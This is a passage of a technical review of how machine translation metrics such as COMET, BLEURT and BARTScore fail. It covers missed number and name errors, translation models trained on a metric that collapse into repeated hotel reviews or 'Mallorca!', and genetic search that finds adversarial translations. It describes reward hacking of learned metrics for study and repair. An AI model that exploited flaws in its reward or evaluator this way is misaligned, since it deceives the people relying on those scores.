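These are averages over all four kinds of change and both directions, with BLEU and chrF++ on a scale from 0 to 100. COMET-20's score fell six times as much for a noun as for a number, while BLEU fell more for a number than for a noun. chrF++ was more sensitive to names than to nouns but slightly less sensitive to numbers. With human translations as references and the changes made to beam search output, COMET-20's penalties grew to 0.068, 0.123 and 0.360, but the penalty for numbers was still the smallest.

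Errors in nouns and numbers are not quite comparable. A wrong letter usually turns a noun into a misspelling, and a random replacement noun often makes the sentence absurd, whereas "1980" is as well formed as "1970". COMET may penalize noun errors more partly because they break the language. But a reader can understand a misspelled noun and has no way to spot a wrong year, so a metric that penalizes the misspelling more is still a poor guide.

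The averages help explain how the translation with "1980" could win. From German to English, replacing one digit in a number lowered COMET-20's score by 0.024, while replacing one letter in a noun lowered it by 0.270. Suppose that COMET scores "Three years after the creation" 0.05 higher than the clumsier "Already three years after the foundation". This invented gap is modest, since the scores of two human translations of the same sentence differed by 0.111 on average. The translation with the wrong year would still score 0.05 − 0.024 = 0.026 higher. If a wrong digit lowered the score as much as a wrong letter, that translation would score 0.22 lower.

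COMET therefore penalises the wrong year, but so lightly that small differences in wording decide which translation is chosen. In the terms defined earlier, a wrong digit alone is close to a missed error, and the chosen translation is an adversarial example because its better wording raises its COMET score while it does worse on a check of the facts. This also explains why COMET had done well on a simpler test at WMT in 2021, where it mostly scored a correct translation above a copy with a swapped number. Even a tiny penalty ranks two texts correctly when they differ only in the number, but a pool of real candidates seldom contains such a pair.

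### What a pool of samples can reveal

This method needs no list of suspected faults, and it finds errors that a real translation model makes. It cannot find the worst text that COMET would accept, because nonsense that the model almost never produces will not be among the 100 samples, however high its score would be. The method also compares COMET with BLEU and chrF++, so a weakness that all three share would be hard to notice. Amrhein and Sennrich also saw some reversed meanings and nonsensical German compounds in the chosen translations, but did not count them.

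They also give no error rate for a sample picked at random, so it is unclear whether choosing with COMET made wrong numbers more common than in the pool, or only removed fewer of them than choosing with a lexical metric did. The second seems more likely for COMET-20, since its score fell slightly when a number was wrong.

The translation models were not state of the art. Beam search made fewer number and name errors than any of the MBR methods, so the weakness should matter less when COMET only scores beam search output. But Amrhein and Sennrich point out that commercial systems still made mistakes with numbers under beam search, and that the weakness would matter if COMET were used in training. Its importance also varies by language pair. According to *REBEAL*, name errors made up 16.5% of the errors in Hebrew–English system output but 1.4% in English–Spanish.

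### Retraining COMET on deliberate errors

COMET may have missed wrong numbers and names because its training data contained too few of them. Amrhein and Sennrich therefore took German–English and English–German system translations from WMT's 2017–2019 data, changed a number or name in each, and subtracted a fixed penalty from its standardised human rating. They added about 61,000 of these examples to about 640,000 original ones and retrained COMET-20 with three penalties.

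| Model | Fall for a number | Fall for a name | Fall for a noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original COMET-20 | 0.037 | 0.068 | 0.232 |
| Retrained, penalty 0.2 | 0.047 | 0.069 | 0.219 |
| Retrained, penalty 0.5 | 0.219 | 0.198 | 0.279 |
| Retrained, penalty 0.8 | 0.393 | 0.343 | 0.337 |

The largest penalty solved the problem only partly, although these averages suggest a full solution. Replacing a single digit, as in the change from 1970 to 1980, still lowered the score less than replacing a letter in a noun (0.305 against 0.394 from German to English). When the retrained model was used to choose among the 100 samples, the F1 score for numbers rose from 90.3 to 92.7 in one direction and from 89.1 to 90.2 in the other, and the score for names rose from 65.3 to 66.5 and from 54.2 to 60.5. From German to English, the retrained model beat chrF++ on numbers and BLEU on names. From English to German,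 it scored below both lexical metrics on numbers and names. It scored below beam search on both in both directions.

When Amrhein and Sennrich raised the share of synthetic data above 10% of the training set, the gain in sensitivity shrank, which they attribute to the falling number of unaltered examples for contrast. They suspect that COMET's low sensitivity ultimately comes from XLM-RoBERTa, the language model inside it. XLM-RoBERTa may learn very similar vectors for different numbers and for rare words such as names, and brief training on ratings may not be enough to separate them. They did not test this, but they cite evidence that language models of the time often failed to fill in how many legs a bird has.

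They also leave open whether human raters had failed to penalize wrong numbers. Later ratings of name errors suggest that raters can be lenient. *REBEAL* reports that raters marked only 19% of name errors as major in an English–Russian dataset and 38% in a Hebrew–English one, although they marked all fifteen as major in an English–Spanish one.

The retraining changed COMET's average correlation with human ratings of whole systems by at most 0.006, even when the penalty for a wrong number grew tenfold. This supports the criticism by Moghe, Fazla and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Translation Meta Evaluation through Translation Accuracy Challenge Sets*, that results averaged over large test sets give no insight into a metric's particular strengths and weaknesses.

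### Better synthetic errors and larger metrics

In *Robust MT evaluation with Sentence-level Multilingual Augmentation*, Alves, Rei and colleagues (2022) created more realistic errors than random digits and letters by hiding a number or name and having a language model fill the gap. They discarded results that were unchanged or malformed. The method can turn "John saw a movie with Bob" into "Mike saw a movie with Bob". They tested many metrics and found that errors in numbers and names were harder for the metrics to detect than other critical errors, with large differences between metrics.

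Retraining on these more plausible errors brought mixed results. In *BLEU Meets COMET*, Glushkova, Zerva and Martins (2023) trained a COMET model on data that was 40% synthetic. Its overall score on the ACES collection of translation errors rose from 9.83 to 11.70, on a scale from −29.1 to 29.1. On DEMETR, where each bad translation contains one deliberate error, τ fell slightly, from 0.875 to 0.873. They also tried aligning the output with the reference and tagging each word piece "OK" or "BAD" to mark where the two differ. This raised τ on DEMETR from 0.875 to 0.924, the ACES score from 9.83 to 10.34, and agreement with MQM ratings from 0.321 to 0.334. But the tags require a reference, so the method cannot be used to improve a reference-free metric.

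*ACES* (Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou, 2022) includes a harder version of the number and name test. In one example, the reference names Michael Jackson, Prince and Madonna as influences on an album. The bad translation copies the reference but replaces "Madonna" with "Garza", while the good one is worded quite differently: "The record was influenced by Madonna, Prince, and Michael Jackson though." Metrics that use a reference lost far more accuracy on such pairs than reference-free metrics did.

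On a wider group of ACES tests, which also covers wrong dates, wrong units and invented words, COMET-20 scored the good translation higher in about 51% of cases and BLEURT in 57%. The version of COMET-22 entered at WMT, which adds a second model trained to mark wrong words, reached 73%, and the best MetricX model reached 86%. chrF managed only 43%, worse than guessing, because many of the bad translations reuse the reference's wording. Lexical metrics had therefore been better at avoiding number errors when used to choose among sampled candidates, but they don't reliably detect this wider range of errors.

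XCOMET may be the strongest repair so far. Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues (2023), in *xCOMET*, trained it partly on DEMETR and synthetic hallucinations. They then changed single details in English texts in which the metric had found no errors. The two versions of XCOMET missed 0% to 3.2% of the wrong numbers and 3.7% to 9.8% of the wrong names. On Chinese–English, the larger version's score typically fell by about 20 points out of 100 for either error. They conclude that the earlier weakness seems to have been fixed, and suggest that the added training data is the reason. XCOMET is also a much larger model, with up to 10.7 billion parameters, so the data may not be the only reason.

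A fall of 20 points should outweigh most differences in wording. But each test changed only one detail in an otherwise clean text, an easy case that COMET had already mostly passed in 2021. The paper also does not report using XCOMET to choose among sampled candidates. Another approach is to check for serious errors separately from the quality score. *Towards Reliable Machine Translation* (2026) describes language models fine-tuned to do this on 171,511 English–German examples. Real errors are scarce even in this much data. In the largest part, taken from WMT 2022, only 8,937 of 155,511 training translations contain a critical error.

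## Translation systems trained until the metric fails, 2023

Training a model on a metric's score, unlike MBR decoding, changes which texts the model is likely to produce, so it can reach texts that would almost never appear in a pool of 100 samples. *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared six metrics by training translation models on one metric at a time and tracking how the other metrics' scores changed. With BLEURT as the reward, one English–German model translated more than a third of a news test set as the same few lines of praise for a hotel.

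### Minimum risk training

Developers usually train a translation model on human translations, adjusting its weights so that each word of the human version becomes more probable given the source and the words before it. This is likelihood training, and it never scores a whole translation. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, brought an alternative over from older statistical systems. The model generates several candidate translations of a sentence, a metric scores each of them against the reference, and training makes the high-scoring candidates more probable. The quantity to minimise is the expected loss, or risk:

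R(θ) = Σ P(ŷ | x; θ) · Δ(ŷ, y)

The sum runs over all training pairs of a source x and a reference y, and over all candidates ŷ for each source. θ is the model's weights, P is the probability the model gives a candidate, and Δ is the loss, which is low when the metric's score is high. Shen and colleagues give an example with three candidates whose losses are −1.0, −0.5 and −0.3. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 has an expected loss of −0.50. If training shifts the probabilities to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the expected loss falls to −0.83.

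Each weight update multiplies a candidate's loss by the gradient of its log-probability, so training needs only the metric's score, not its derivative. Any metric can therefore serve as the loss, whether a formula like BLEU or a large neural network.

Summing over every possible translation is infeasible, so training uses a small set of candidates instead. Yan and colleagues used the 12 best candidates from beam search. They followed *Classical Structured Prediction Losses for Sequence to Sequence Learning* (Edunov, Ott and colleagues, 2017), which rescales the candidates' probabilities to add up to 1. Training then raises the probability of candidates that score better than the weighted average of their set and lowers the probability of those that score worse. Edunov and colleagues also got better results by generating fresh candidates at every step than by using a fixed set (32.85 BLEU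 against 32.44). Fresh candidates matter for finding adversarial examples too. If the metric overrates a phrase, the first update makes that phrase slightly more common in the next set of candidates, and after many updates the model can produce text that the original model would hardly ever have produced.

The method does not damage translations by itself. When Shen and colleagues used BLEU as the metric for Chinese–English, the score on their validation set rose from 30.5 to 36.7. Two people compared 100 pairs of translations without knowing which system produced which, and preferred the new model in about 54% of cases and the old one in about 23%.

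### What happened when BLEURT was the reward

Yan and colleagues trained translation models between English and German, Chinese and Finnish, in both directions, on 1.3 to 4.3 million sentence pairs per language pair. After likelihood training, they fine-tuned each model on one of six metrics: BLEU, BERTScore, BLEURT, COMET, UniTE and BARTScore. They used two versions of UniTE, one that reads only the output and the reference and one that also reads the source. BARTScore is not trained on human ratings. It scores a text by the probability that the language model BART assigns to it, given the reference or the source. From each run, they kept the model with the highest score on the optimised metric, as a developer with no second metric would.

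In most runs, the other metrics improved along with the optimised one and then fell slightly. BLEURT behaved very differently depending on the direction of translation.

| Direction | Steps until BLEURT peaked | BLEURT | BLEU | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 5,750 | +15.0% | −100.0% | −435.0% |
| English–Chinese | 3,500 | +29.0% | −96.8% | −349.4% |
| English–Finnish | 1,400 | +2.2% | −51.2% | −8.0% |
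| German–English | 100 | +0.4% | −1.3% | +2.6% |
| Chinese–English | 550 | +1.7% | −7.1% | +12.0% |
| Finnish–English | 250 | +0.3% | −3.7% | +1.0% |

The percentages are changes from each score's value after likelihood training. A fall of more than 100% means a positive score turned negative. COMET's −435% therefore shows that the translations had become terrible, but the exact figure depends on where zero falls on COMET's scale.

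Yan and colleagues examined the English–German translations that the model with the highest BLEURT score produced for the 3,003 test sentences. One German text appeared 689 times. It begins "Lage vom Hotel war grundsätzlich bestens" ("Location of the hotel was basically excellent") and then praises the staff, twice using the non-word "hilfehilfsbereit", roughly "help-helpful". A second text, which differed only in the capital P of "HotelPersonal", appeared 386 times. Together the two texts made up 36% of the output.

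The hotel text is a universal text, one that a metric scores highly whatever the source or reference. The experiment used BLEURT-20, which gives scores from roughly 0 for a random output to 1 for a perfect one. The hotel text scored 0.87 against the reference "123", 0.90 against "a" and 0.83 against "May the sunshine always be with you." These three references were hand-picked and none is German, so they are weak evidence by themselves. The stronger evidence is that BLEURT's score rose by 15% while the model was producing this text for news sentences of every kind. No human raters took part, but a hotel review is clearly a bad translation of a news sentence.

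The collapse did not lower every held-out metric. In English–Chinese, BLEU fell by 97% but BARTScore improved by 2.4%. A developer who checked only BARTScore would have concluded that training was going well.

In the three directions into English, BLEURT rose by less than 2% and peaked within 550 steps. COMET rose too. The training apparently found no way to raise BLEURT much further, though a different search might have. Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021), in *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*, had already trained models on an earlier version of BLEURT, using a loss that compares only the best and worst of ten candidates. They saw no collapse either when translating into English from German, Romanian, Russian and Japanese. BLEU fell in three of the four pairs, with the largest drop in Japanese–English, from 28.8 to 20.8.

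Shu and colleagues then asked crowd workers to compare the BLEURT-trained models with the original ones in the three language pairs where BLEU had fallen. The workers judged that the new translation kept more of the content in 23% of cases and less in 17%. Accuracy of meaning was nearly even (24% against 22%), and in Japanese–English the original model did slightly better. Each pair had only 50 sentences, so these differences amount to a handful of sentences. Still, they suggest that BLEU can fall without the translations getting worse.

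### BARTScore, COMET and UniTE

BARTScore failed more widely than BLEURT. Training on it removed nearly all of the BLEU score in five of the six directions. The exception was Finnish–English, where BARTScore rose by only 1.2% and BLEU fell by 7.9%. In German–English, the two most frequent outputs of the BARTScore-trained model were the word "Mallorca!" repeated many times. Yan and colleagues counted 141 copies of one and 137 of the other, together about 9% of the test set.

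They also tried a variant of BARTScore that measures only how probable the reference is given the output, instead of combining both directions. This time, training produced a universal suffix, a string that could follow a correct translation without lowering its score. This is harder to notice than a repeated "Mallorca!" because the output still contains the right translation.

Training on COMET caused no collapse in any of the six translation directions. In English–German, COMET rose by 13.4%, both versions of UniTE by about 10% and BLEURT by 1.7%, while BLEU fell by 14.8%. BLEU also fell in the other five directions, by 2.6% to 12.2%. Yan and colleagues suggest that the model was moving towards translations close to the reference in meaning but different in wording. That is plausible given what Shu and colleagues' raters saw, but nobody rated the COMET-trained model's translations, and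 a wrong word can lower BLEU just as a synonym can.

When Yan and colleagues trained the English–German model on the version of UniTE that reads the source, the UniTE score rose by 21.7%, while the lexical metric BLEU fell by 39.1% and the learned metrics COMET and BLEURT fell by 4.3% and 2.4%. This is disagreement in the sense defined earlier, but it is far milder than in the hotel-review case and easy to miss when checking for collapses.

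COMET may still have universal texts, even though training with it didn't lead to a collapse. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that beam search has its own biases and that other ways of generating candidates might change the results. Later researchers searched for universal texts directly, without training a translation model.

### Two explanations for the universal texts

Yan and colleagues propose two causes. The first is that some sentences are very frequent in the training data. Their English–German data contains many hotel reviews, with repeated variations on "The room was clean and comfortable." A model trained on such data can easily produce hotel reviews, so they turn up among its candidate translations, and training then reinforces them because BLEURT scores them highly.

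There is good evidence for the first half of this. *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt, 2021) showed that particular patterns of noise in the training data can make a model produce repetitive text or text unrelated to the source. In *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (Guerreiro, Voita and Martins, 2022), a German–English model trained only on likelihood, without a metric, translated a sentence about moving into one's room and admiring the view as "The staff were very friendly and helpful." It turned another, about the price of bus and underground tickets in Stockholm, into a sentence about a hotel near the station. Professional translators marked 44 different outputs of this model as completely detached from the source. Only four were exact copies of training sentences, but the others contained long stretches that were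 frequent in the training data. So models of this kind do sometimes fall back on hotel reviews, though very rarely when training doesn't reward it.

Frequent sentences don't explain why BLEURT gives the review a high score. Yan and colleagues suggest that BLEURT's own training data shares the problem because it derives from the same corpus. That seems doubtful, since the human ratings that Sellam and colleagues used to train the original BLEURT were for translations of news test sets, which are unlikely to contain thousands of hotel reviews. The results in the other directions also suggest that frequent sentences aren't enough to cause a collapse. The German–English model learned from the same sentence pairs, including the hotel reviews, and did not collapse under BLEURT. The English–German model did not collapse under COMET. For English–Chinese, which did collapse, Yan and colleagues don't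 describe the repeated texts or look for their origin in the data.

A better explanation for the split by direction may be that BLEURT was trained on fewer ratings of text in languages other than English. In *Learning Compact Metrics for MT*, Pu, Chung and colleagues (2021) used 479,000 rated translations in 12 languages to train the kind of multilingual model on which BLEURT-20 is based, and they describe the set as "heavily skewed towards English". With fewer German or Chinese examples, training would constrain BLEURT's scores less in those languages. But COMET was trained on ratings from the same WMT competitions and did not fail in any of the six directions, so the skew cannot be the whole explanation either.

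The second proposed cause is the way a metric is built, which is a convincing explanation for BARTScore. It gives high scores to text that a language model can easily predict, and after ten repetitions of "Mallorca!" an eleventh is very easy to predict. Yan and colleagues note that translation models produce similar repetitions early in training. UvA-MT, another probability-based metric, seems to have the same weakness, since it scored nonsense from a barely trained model about as highly as good translations.

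The explanation does not work for BLEURT, because COMET and UniTE are also learned metrics and only BLEURT collapsed. BLEURT does not read the source and reads the output and reference jointly, but these features alone cannot explain the collapse, since one version of UniTE shares both and did not collapse. The cause must be something more specific to BLEURT-20, such as its pretrained model, its synthetic data or the details of its training. Removing the hotel reviews from the translation data and repeating the run would test their role, but Yan and colleagues did not report such an experiment.

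### Mixing in likelihood, or a second metric

Yan and colleagues tried two repairs on the English–German run that had collapsed under BLEURT. One was to keep some likelihood training:

L = λ · L_risk + (1 − λ) · L_likelihood

A model that produces the hotel review for every source gives the real translations very low probability, so its likelihood loss is large. As the likelihood loss's share of the training objective grew, the drops in the other metrics gradually disappeared. The best results came with λ at 0.4 or 0.6, where BLEU and BERTScore stayed about level and the learned metrics rose.

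Edunov and colleagues had already mixed the two losses in 2017, with BLEU as the metric, and found that giving likelihood a weight of 0.3 worked better than minimum risk training alone (32.85 BLEU against 32.45). The collapse under BLEURT therefore came from a harsher kind of training than they had recommended. Such training is a good stress test of the metric, but its results are a poor guide to how often a sensibly designed training run would fail.

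Stopping training early is another option. Before the collapse, the model trained on BLEURT alone had gained more on BLEURT, COMET and UniTE than the models with mixed losses, though it lost some BLEU and BERTScore. But BLEURT was still rising when the translations collapsed, so a developer would need a held-out metric to know when to stop.

The other fix was to reward two metrics together. With BLEURT and BERTScore combined, BLEU and BERTScore stayed roughly the same, while COMET and UniTE rose clearly. With BLEURT and COMET combined, COMET and UniTE rose by about 14.5%. The first result is more persuasive because neither COMET nor UniTE was used in that training, whereas COMET was part of the reward in the second, and UniTE scores tend to move with COMET scores.

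To check for universal texts, Yan and colleagues computed the entropy of the output sentences:

H = −Σ p · log₂ p

Here p is the share of outputs identical to a given sentence, and the sum runs over all distinct sentences. If all 3,003 outputs are different, H is log₂ 3,003, or 11.55. The human references reach this value.

| Reward | Entropy of the outputs |
|---|---|
| BLEURT alone | 6.58 |
| BLEURT and BERTScore | 11.55 |
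| BLEURT and COMET | 11.55 |

About 96 different sentences used equally often would give an entropy of 6.58. If only the two hotel texts had been repeated, the entropy would have been about 8.3, so many of the other outputs must also have been repeats. With either pair of metrics, practically every output was unique.

Entropy is a crude check, however. It counts "Hotelpersonal" and "HotelPersonal" as different sentences, and a model could maximize it by adding a different number to the end of each hotel review. Scores on metrics not used in training are better evidence that the repair worked. Adding a second metric helps only when it gives low scores to the texts that the first one overrates. COMET scored the hotel reviews very low, so combining the two metrics prevented that exploit, but the string that Mu and Lim built for summaries scored well on several metrics. The evidence for both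 repairs also comes from only one metric in one translation direction, with no human ratings. Combining metrics has nevertheless become common advice. *RIVAL* (2025) lists ensembles of reward models among the defences against reward hacking, in which a system exploits flaws in its reward, and *Mending the Holes* (2026) still treats reward hacking as an unsolved problem in multilingual translation.

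### Faults that all the metrics share

Yan and colleagues point out that their method reveals a fault in one metric only if some other metric doesn't have it. They also found that metrics built on the same pretrained model tend to give correlated scores. COMET and UniTE, both based on XLM-RoBERTa, were among the most strongly correlated pairs for translation into English.

This weakens the good result for COMET. The clearest sign that training on COMET improved the translations was a rise in UniTE, the metric most likely to share COMET's faults. Amrhein and Sennrich had found that COMET barely penalises wrong numbers, and they suspected that XLM-RoBERTa was the cause. If they are right, a model trained on COMET could get more years and prices wrong while its COMET and UniTE scores both rose. The fall in BLEU is not enough to tell whether this happened, and Yan and colleagues did not count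 wrong numbers or names in the COMET-trained translations.

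## Genetic search and the first counts of disagreement, 2023

The hotel reviews that Yan and colleagues found with BLEURT were limited to texts that their translation model could produce easily. Jon and Bojar removed that limit by editing the translations directly. Their program swaps, adds and deletes words, keeps the changes that raise a metric's score, and repeats this hundreds of times. It handles each sentence separately, so they could count how often one metric's score rose while another's fell.

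### How the search works

A genetic algorithm keeps a large population of candidate solutions, lets the better ones reproduce, alters their offspring and repeats the process. Here each candidate is a translation, and its genes are its tokens (roughly, words and punctuation marks). An empty slot follows every token, and extra empty slots at the end bring all the candidates to the same length. Filling an empty slot inserts a word, and emptying a full one deletes a word. The metric scores the translation without the empty slots.

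For each source sentence, the translation model supplies 40 candidates, 20 from beam search and 20 sampled at random. The program copies each of them 50 times, which makes a population of 2,000, and then repeats these steps:

1. The optimised metric scores every text. This score is the text's fitness.
2. Each text enters a tournament with two others picked at random, and the best of the three becomes a parent.
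3. The program goes through the parents in pairs. With a probability of 10%, it cuts both texts of a pair at the same random position and swaps everything after the cut.
4. Each gene has a small chance of mutating into a random entry from an English word list, or into an empty slot.

For example, take two translations of the Italian sentence used earlier, with a dot for each empty slot and the full stops left out:

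Parent 1: We · do · not · speak · Italian ·

Parent 2: None · of · us · speaks · Italian ·

Each has ten genes. A cut after the sixth gene produces these children:

Child 1: We · do · not · speaks · Italian ·

Child 2: None · of · us · speak · Italian ·

Child 1 is ungrammatical, but child 2 is a sound translation that is new to the population. Suppose a mutation then fills the empty slot after "speak" in child 2 with the word "fluent". The text becomes "None of us speak fluent Italian", although the source does not mention fluency. If the metric scores this text higher than the others, the text will win its tournaments and spread through the population.

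The chance that a word changes into another is one divided by the number of genes, or 10% per word in this example. Insertions and deletions are each a tenth as likely. About half the children in the example would therefore pass through this step unchanged.

Selection works much faster than mutation. With tournament selection alone, the best of the 40 starting texts would grow from 50 copies to over 99% of the population in five generations. The search runs for 300 generations, so it probably spends most of its time editing the descendants of a few good candidates. *Thesis proposal* (Jon, 2024) notes that the final text never scores below the best starting candidate on the optimised metric.

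With a population of 2,000 over 300 generations, the genetic search scores up to 600,000 texts for each source sentence, although many are duplicates. With COMET-20 and COMET-QE combined as the fitness function, 150 sentences took five days on one graphics card, or about 48 minutes each. Jon and Bojar therefore used only the first 150 sentences of WMT's 2018 Czech–English news test.

### Disagreement in 150 sentences

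Jon and Bojar ran the search separately on COMET-20, COMET-QE and BLEU. They wanted to expose faults rather than produce usable translations, so they gave COMET-20 and BLEU the human reference, which COMET-QE doesn't need. They used UniTE as the held-out metric because they considered it the most trustworthy: it was the newest, correlated well with human ratings and came from a different team than COMET.

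They counted a sentence as an adversarial example if the optimised metric rose and UniTE fell, each by more than 0.001.

| Optimised metric | Sentences where it rose | Of these, UniTE fell | Share of all 150 | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET-20 | 128 | 57 | 38% | 31–46% |
| COMET-QE | 148 | 142 | 95% | 90–97% |
| BLEU | 150 | 113 | 75% | 68–82% |

The ranges reflect sampling error only and treat the 150 sentences as independent.

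The comparison starts from whichever of the 40 candidates scored best on the optimised metric, not from the translation a user would normally have received. UniTE's starting score is for that same candidate, so one Czech sentence that appears in the published examples for all three metrics has a different starting translation and UniTE score for each. For COMET-20 this is a demanding baseline, because the metric scores candidates against the human reference. The chosen candidates averaged 0.477 on UniTE, and the model's most probable outputs averaged 0.300. A text can therefore count as an adversarial example and still be better than the model's most probable output.

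When the search raised COMET-20, UniTE fell in 45% of cases. That is close to chance, so a gain in COMET-20 was almost no help in predicting whether UniTE would rise or fall. When the search raised COMET-QE, UniTE fell in 96% of cases.

The average scores show the same contrast. These come from single runs with the same word list, over the same 150 sentences.

| Optimised metric | Its own score, before and after | UniTE, before and after |
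|---|---|---|
| COMET-20 | 0.715 → 0.837 | 0.477 → 0.474 |
| COMET-QE | 0.384 → 0.551 | 0.327 → −0.326 |
| BLEU | 43.2 → 54.0 | 0.324 → −0.249 |

When the search optimised COMET-20, the rises and falls in UniTE scores almost cancelled out. When it optimised COMET-QE, UniTE scores fell far below those for the model's ordinary output. On the COMET-QE texts, BLEURT also fell from 0.714 to 0.535 and COMET-20 from 0.539 to 0.121. The reference-based COMET-20 therefore gave much lower scores to texts that the reference-free COMET-QE scored highly.

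### Rare words and added names

The search with COMET-QE produced strange texts. For a Czech sentence reporting that a chef killed a model, the best starting candidate was "Model was killed by chef." The search turned it into "Model Kiranti Tarkio killed by molluscan stalkier", which raised the COMET-QE score from 0.28 to 0.64 but lowered the UniTE score from 0.70 to −1.22. The search also turned "It is intimate." into "Npaktos intimate", which raised the COMET-QE score from 0.64 to 0.81.

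Jon and Bojar saw the same pattern in many of the sentences. The search added names and adjectives, often very rare ones, and almost always dropped the punctuation. They suggest that COMET-QE may overrate texts that are long or more specific than the source. Length in words cannot be the whole explanation, since "Npaktos intimate" is shorter than the sentence it replaced. But COMET's encoder splits rare words into several pieces, so the text may not be shorter when counted in those pieces. Nobody has separated the effect of length from the effect of specificity.

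They also found that the search could sometimes make an unrelated, deceptive message outscore the real translation on COMET-QE.

COMET-20's faults were similar but milder. In a sentence about a cycling trip through Moravia, the starting candidate already gave the place wrongly as "Moray", and the search changed it to "Christiania". The COMET-20 score rose from 0.83 to 0.95, while the UniTE score fell from 0.58 to 0.07. This supports Amrhein and Sennrich's finding that COMET barely penalises wrong names, though a light penalty alone does not explain why the score rose. In another sentence, the search replaced "accusation" with "accubation", the act of reclining at a meal. Sometimes it doubled the punctuation instead of removing it.

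COMET-20 also went badly wrong on at least one idiom. "Jako by se nechumelilo" means roughly "as if nothing were happening", though its literal meaning is "as if it weren't snowing". The best starting candidate, which had somebody "snubbing", was already wrong and scored −0.24. The nonsensical "As if it didn't affaite mommet" scored 0.69, even though COMET-20 had the human reference as input. This is one hand-picked case, and the averages suggest it was not typical of COMET-20.

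With BLEU, the search kept the phrases that matched the reference and filled the gaps with junk. Several outputs end in unrelated words, such as "Hopedale Semitize" after a sentence about a travel warning. BLEU's penalty for short outputs probably explains these endings, because a few extra words can make a text long enough to avoid the penalty.

### Runs meant to improve translations

Jon and Bojar also used the search to find better translations. In these runs the program had no access to the human reference, so reference-based metrics compared each text with the starting candidates, as in MBR decoding. The two researchers then used UniTE, with the human reference, to compare the result with two baselines: the model's most probable output and the starting candidate with the highest score on the same fitness function.

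| Fitness | UniTE rose / fell, against most probable output | UniTE rose / fell, against best starting candidate |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 22% / 29% | 1% / 7% |
| chrF | 13% / 69% | 1% / 65% |
| COMET-20 | 54% / 39% | 23% / 32% |
| COMET-20, COMET-QE and BLEU summed | 62% / 35% | 43% / 35% |

UniTE stayed the same in the remaining sentences.

The 39% for COMET-20 and the 38% in the earlier count have different baselines. The closer equivalent to the 38% is the 32% in the last column, which compares the search's output with the candidate that COMET-20 would have picked from the original 40. In that comparison, the search on COMET-20 harmed more sentences than it helped, although it helped more than it harmed when compared with the most probable output. The gain therefore came from choosing well among existing translations, and the editing then lost some of it.

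Summing three metrics gave better results. The editing now raised UniTE in 43% of sentences and lowered it in 35%, or about 65 sentences against 52, a gap that chance could easily produce. The averages are more convincing. UniTE rose from 0.369 for the best starting candidates to 0.395 after the search, a gain Jon and Bojar found statistically significant. But BLEURT and a smaller COMET model gave higher scores to the unedited candidates, so the conclusion about whether editing improved the translations depends on which held-out metric is used.

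Combining the metrics removed the worst damage. The combined fitness function included COMET-QE, which on its own had pushed UniTE scores close to zero or below, depending on which words the search could use. The other two metrics evidently penalised most of the texts that COMET-QE overrated, much as the hotel reviews stopped when Yan and colleagues added COMET to BLEURT as a reward. UniTE scores still fell for more than a third of the sentences.

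### How reliable are 38% and 95%?

The ranges for COMET-20 and COMET-QE are too far apart for sampling error alone to explain the gap. But the true uncertainty is larger than the table shows. Most of the published examples seem to come from three news stories, about a travel warning for Missouri, a murder in Croydon and a shop called Intimity. Sentences from the same story share names and vocabulary, so 150 of them carry less information than 150 unrelated ones. The search is also random, so another run would give somewhat different counts.

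The tiny margin matters more for COMET-20 than for UniTE. The smallest fall among the published examples is 0.06, but Jon and Bojar do not report how the falls are distributed, so some of the 57 sentences may have become only trivially worse, or no worse at all. A larger margin could lower COMET-20's 38% considerably, but it would probably change UniTE's 95% much less, because UniTE's average drop of 0.65 cannot come mainly from trivial changes.

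UniTE, the only held-out metric in the count, has the same type of encoder as COMET. If they share weaknesses, the counts for both COMET models would be too low, and COMET-20 might look better relative to BLEU than it should. BLEURT is a useful check because it starts from a different pretrained model. Its average score fell by 0.011 in the COMET-20 run, 0.156 in the BLEU run and 0.179 in the COMET-QE run, which puts the three metrics in the same order as UniTE does. But Jon and Bojar did not count the individual sentences on which BLEURT disagreed.

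No human raters judged the adversarial examples. That hardly matters for "molluscan stalkier", but it does matter for sentences in which one word changed and UniTE's score moved slightly, because that score could be too high or too low.

The most serious complication in applying the counts to real use is that the search had access to the reference. A search that raises COMET-20 with this access tends to move the text towards a good human translation, which also raises UniTE. A search on COMET-QE has no such guidance. Runs without a reference allow a more even comparison. When the search on COMET-20 used the word list and compared texts only with the starting candidates, the UniTE score went from 0.341 to 0.339, while for COMET-QE it again went from 0.327 to −0.326. The finding that reference-free COMET is less robust than the reference-based version therefore holds even without access to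 a human translation.

Part of the reason is that the search found little to exploit in COMET-20 in that setting. Only 28% of the final texts for COMET-20 were new, compared with 99% for COMET-QE. COMET-20 may give low scores to texts full of rare words because it compares them with the 40 starting candidates, which they don't resemble. COMET-QE compares them only with the Czech source. This explanation is plausible, but Jon and Bojar did not test it, and the two models may differ in other ways.

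BLEU's 75%, by contrast, depends heavily on the reference. In the improvement runs, where BLEU could compare texts only with one another, the UniTE score was unchanged in 92% of sentences. Jon and Bojar explain that a purely reference-based metric already gives its best score to the candidate most like all the others, so there is no pressure to edit it. This explanation fits BLEU but not chrF, because the search did raise chrF scores by editing, and UniTE scores fell sharply as a result.

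The word list also affects the counts. Jon and Bojar repeated the reference-based search on COMET-20 with a more sensible vocabulary, drawn from the starting candidates and a dictionary's translations of the source words. COMET-20 reached 0.897, compared with 0.837 with the word list, and UniTE rose to 0.588 instead of staying near 0.477. So when the right words were available, a higher COMET-20 score usually meant a better translation, at least as measured by UniTE. The 38% is partly due to the search having to use very rare words. When the search optimized COMET-QE, UniTE still fell from 0.327 to 0.032 even with the better vocabulary.

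The 95% for COMET-QE is therefore strong evidence of a real weakness, even if the exact rate is uncertain. The 38% for COMET-20 is weaker evidence about the metric, because the margin, the baseline and the vocabulary could all change it substantially. Both figures show what a long search can do to a sentence, not how often the metrics err on ordinary translations. A reranker that picks from 40 existing candidates searches far less extensively.

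### Newer metrics

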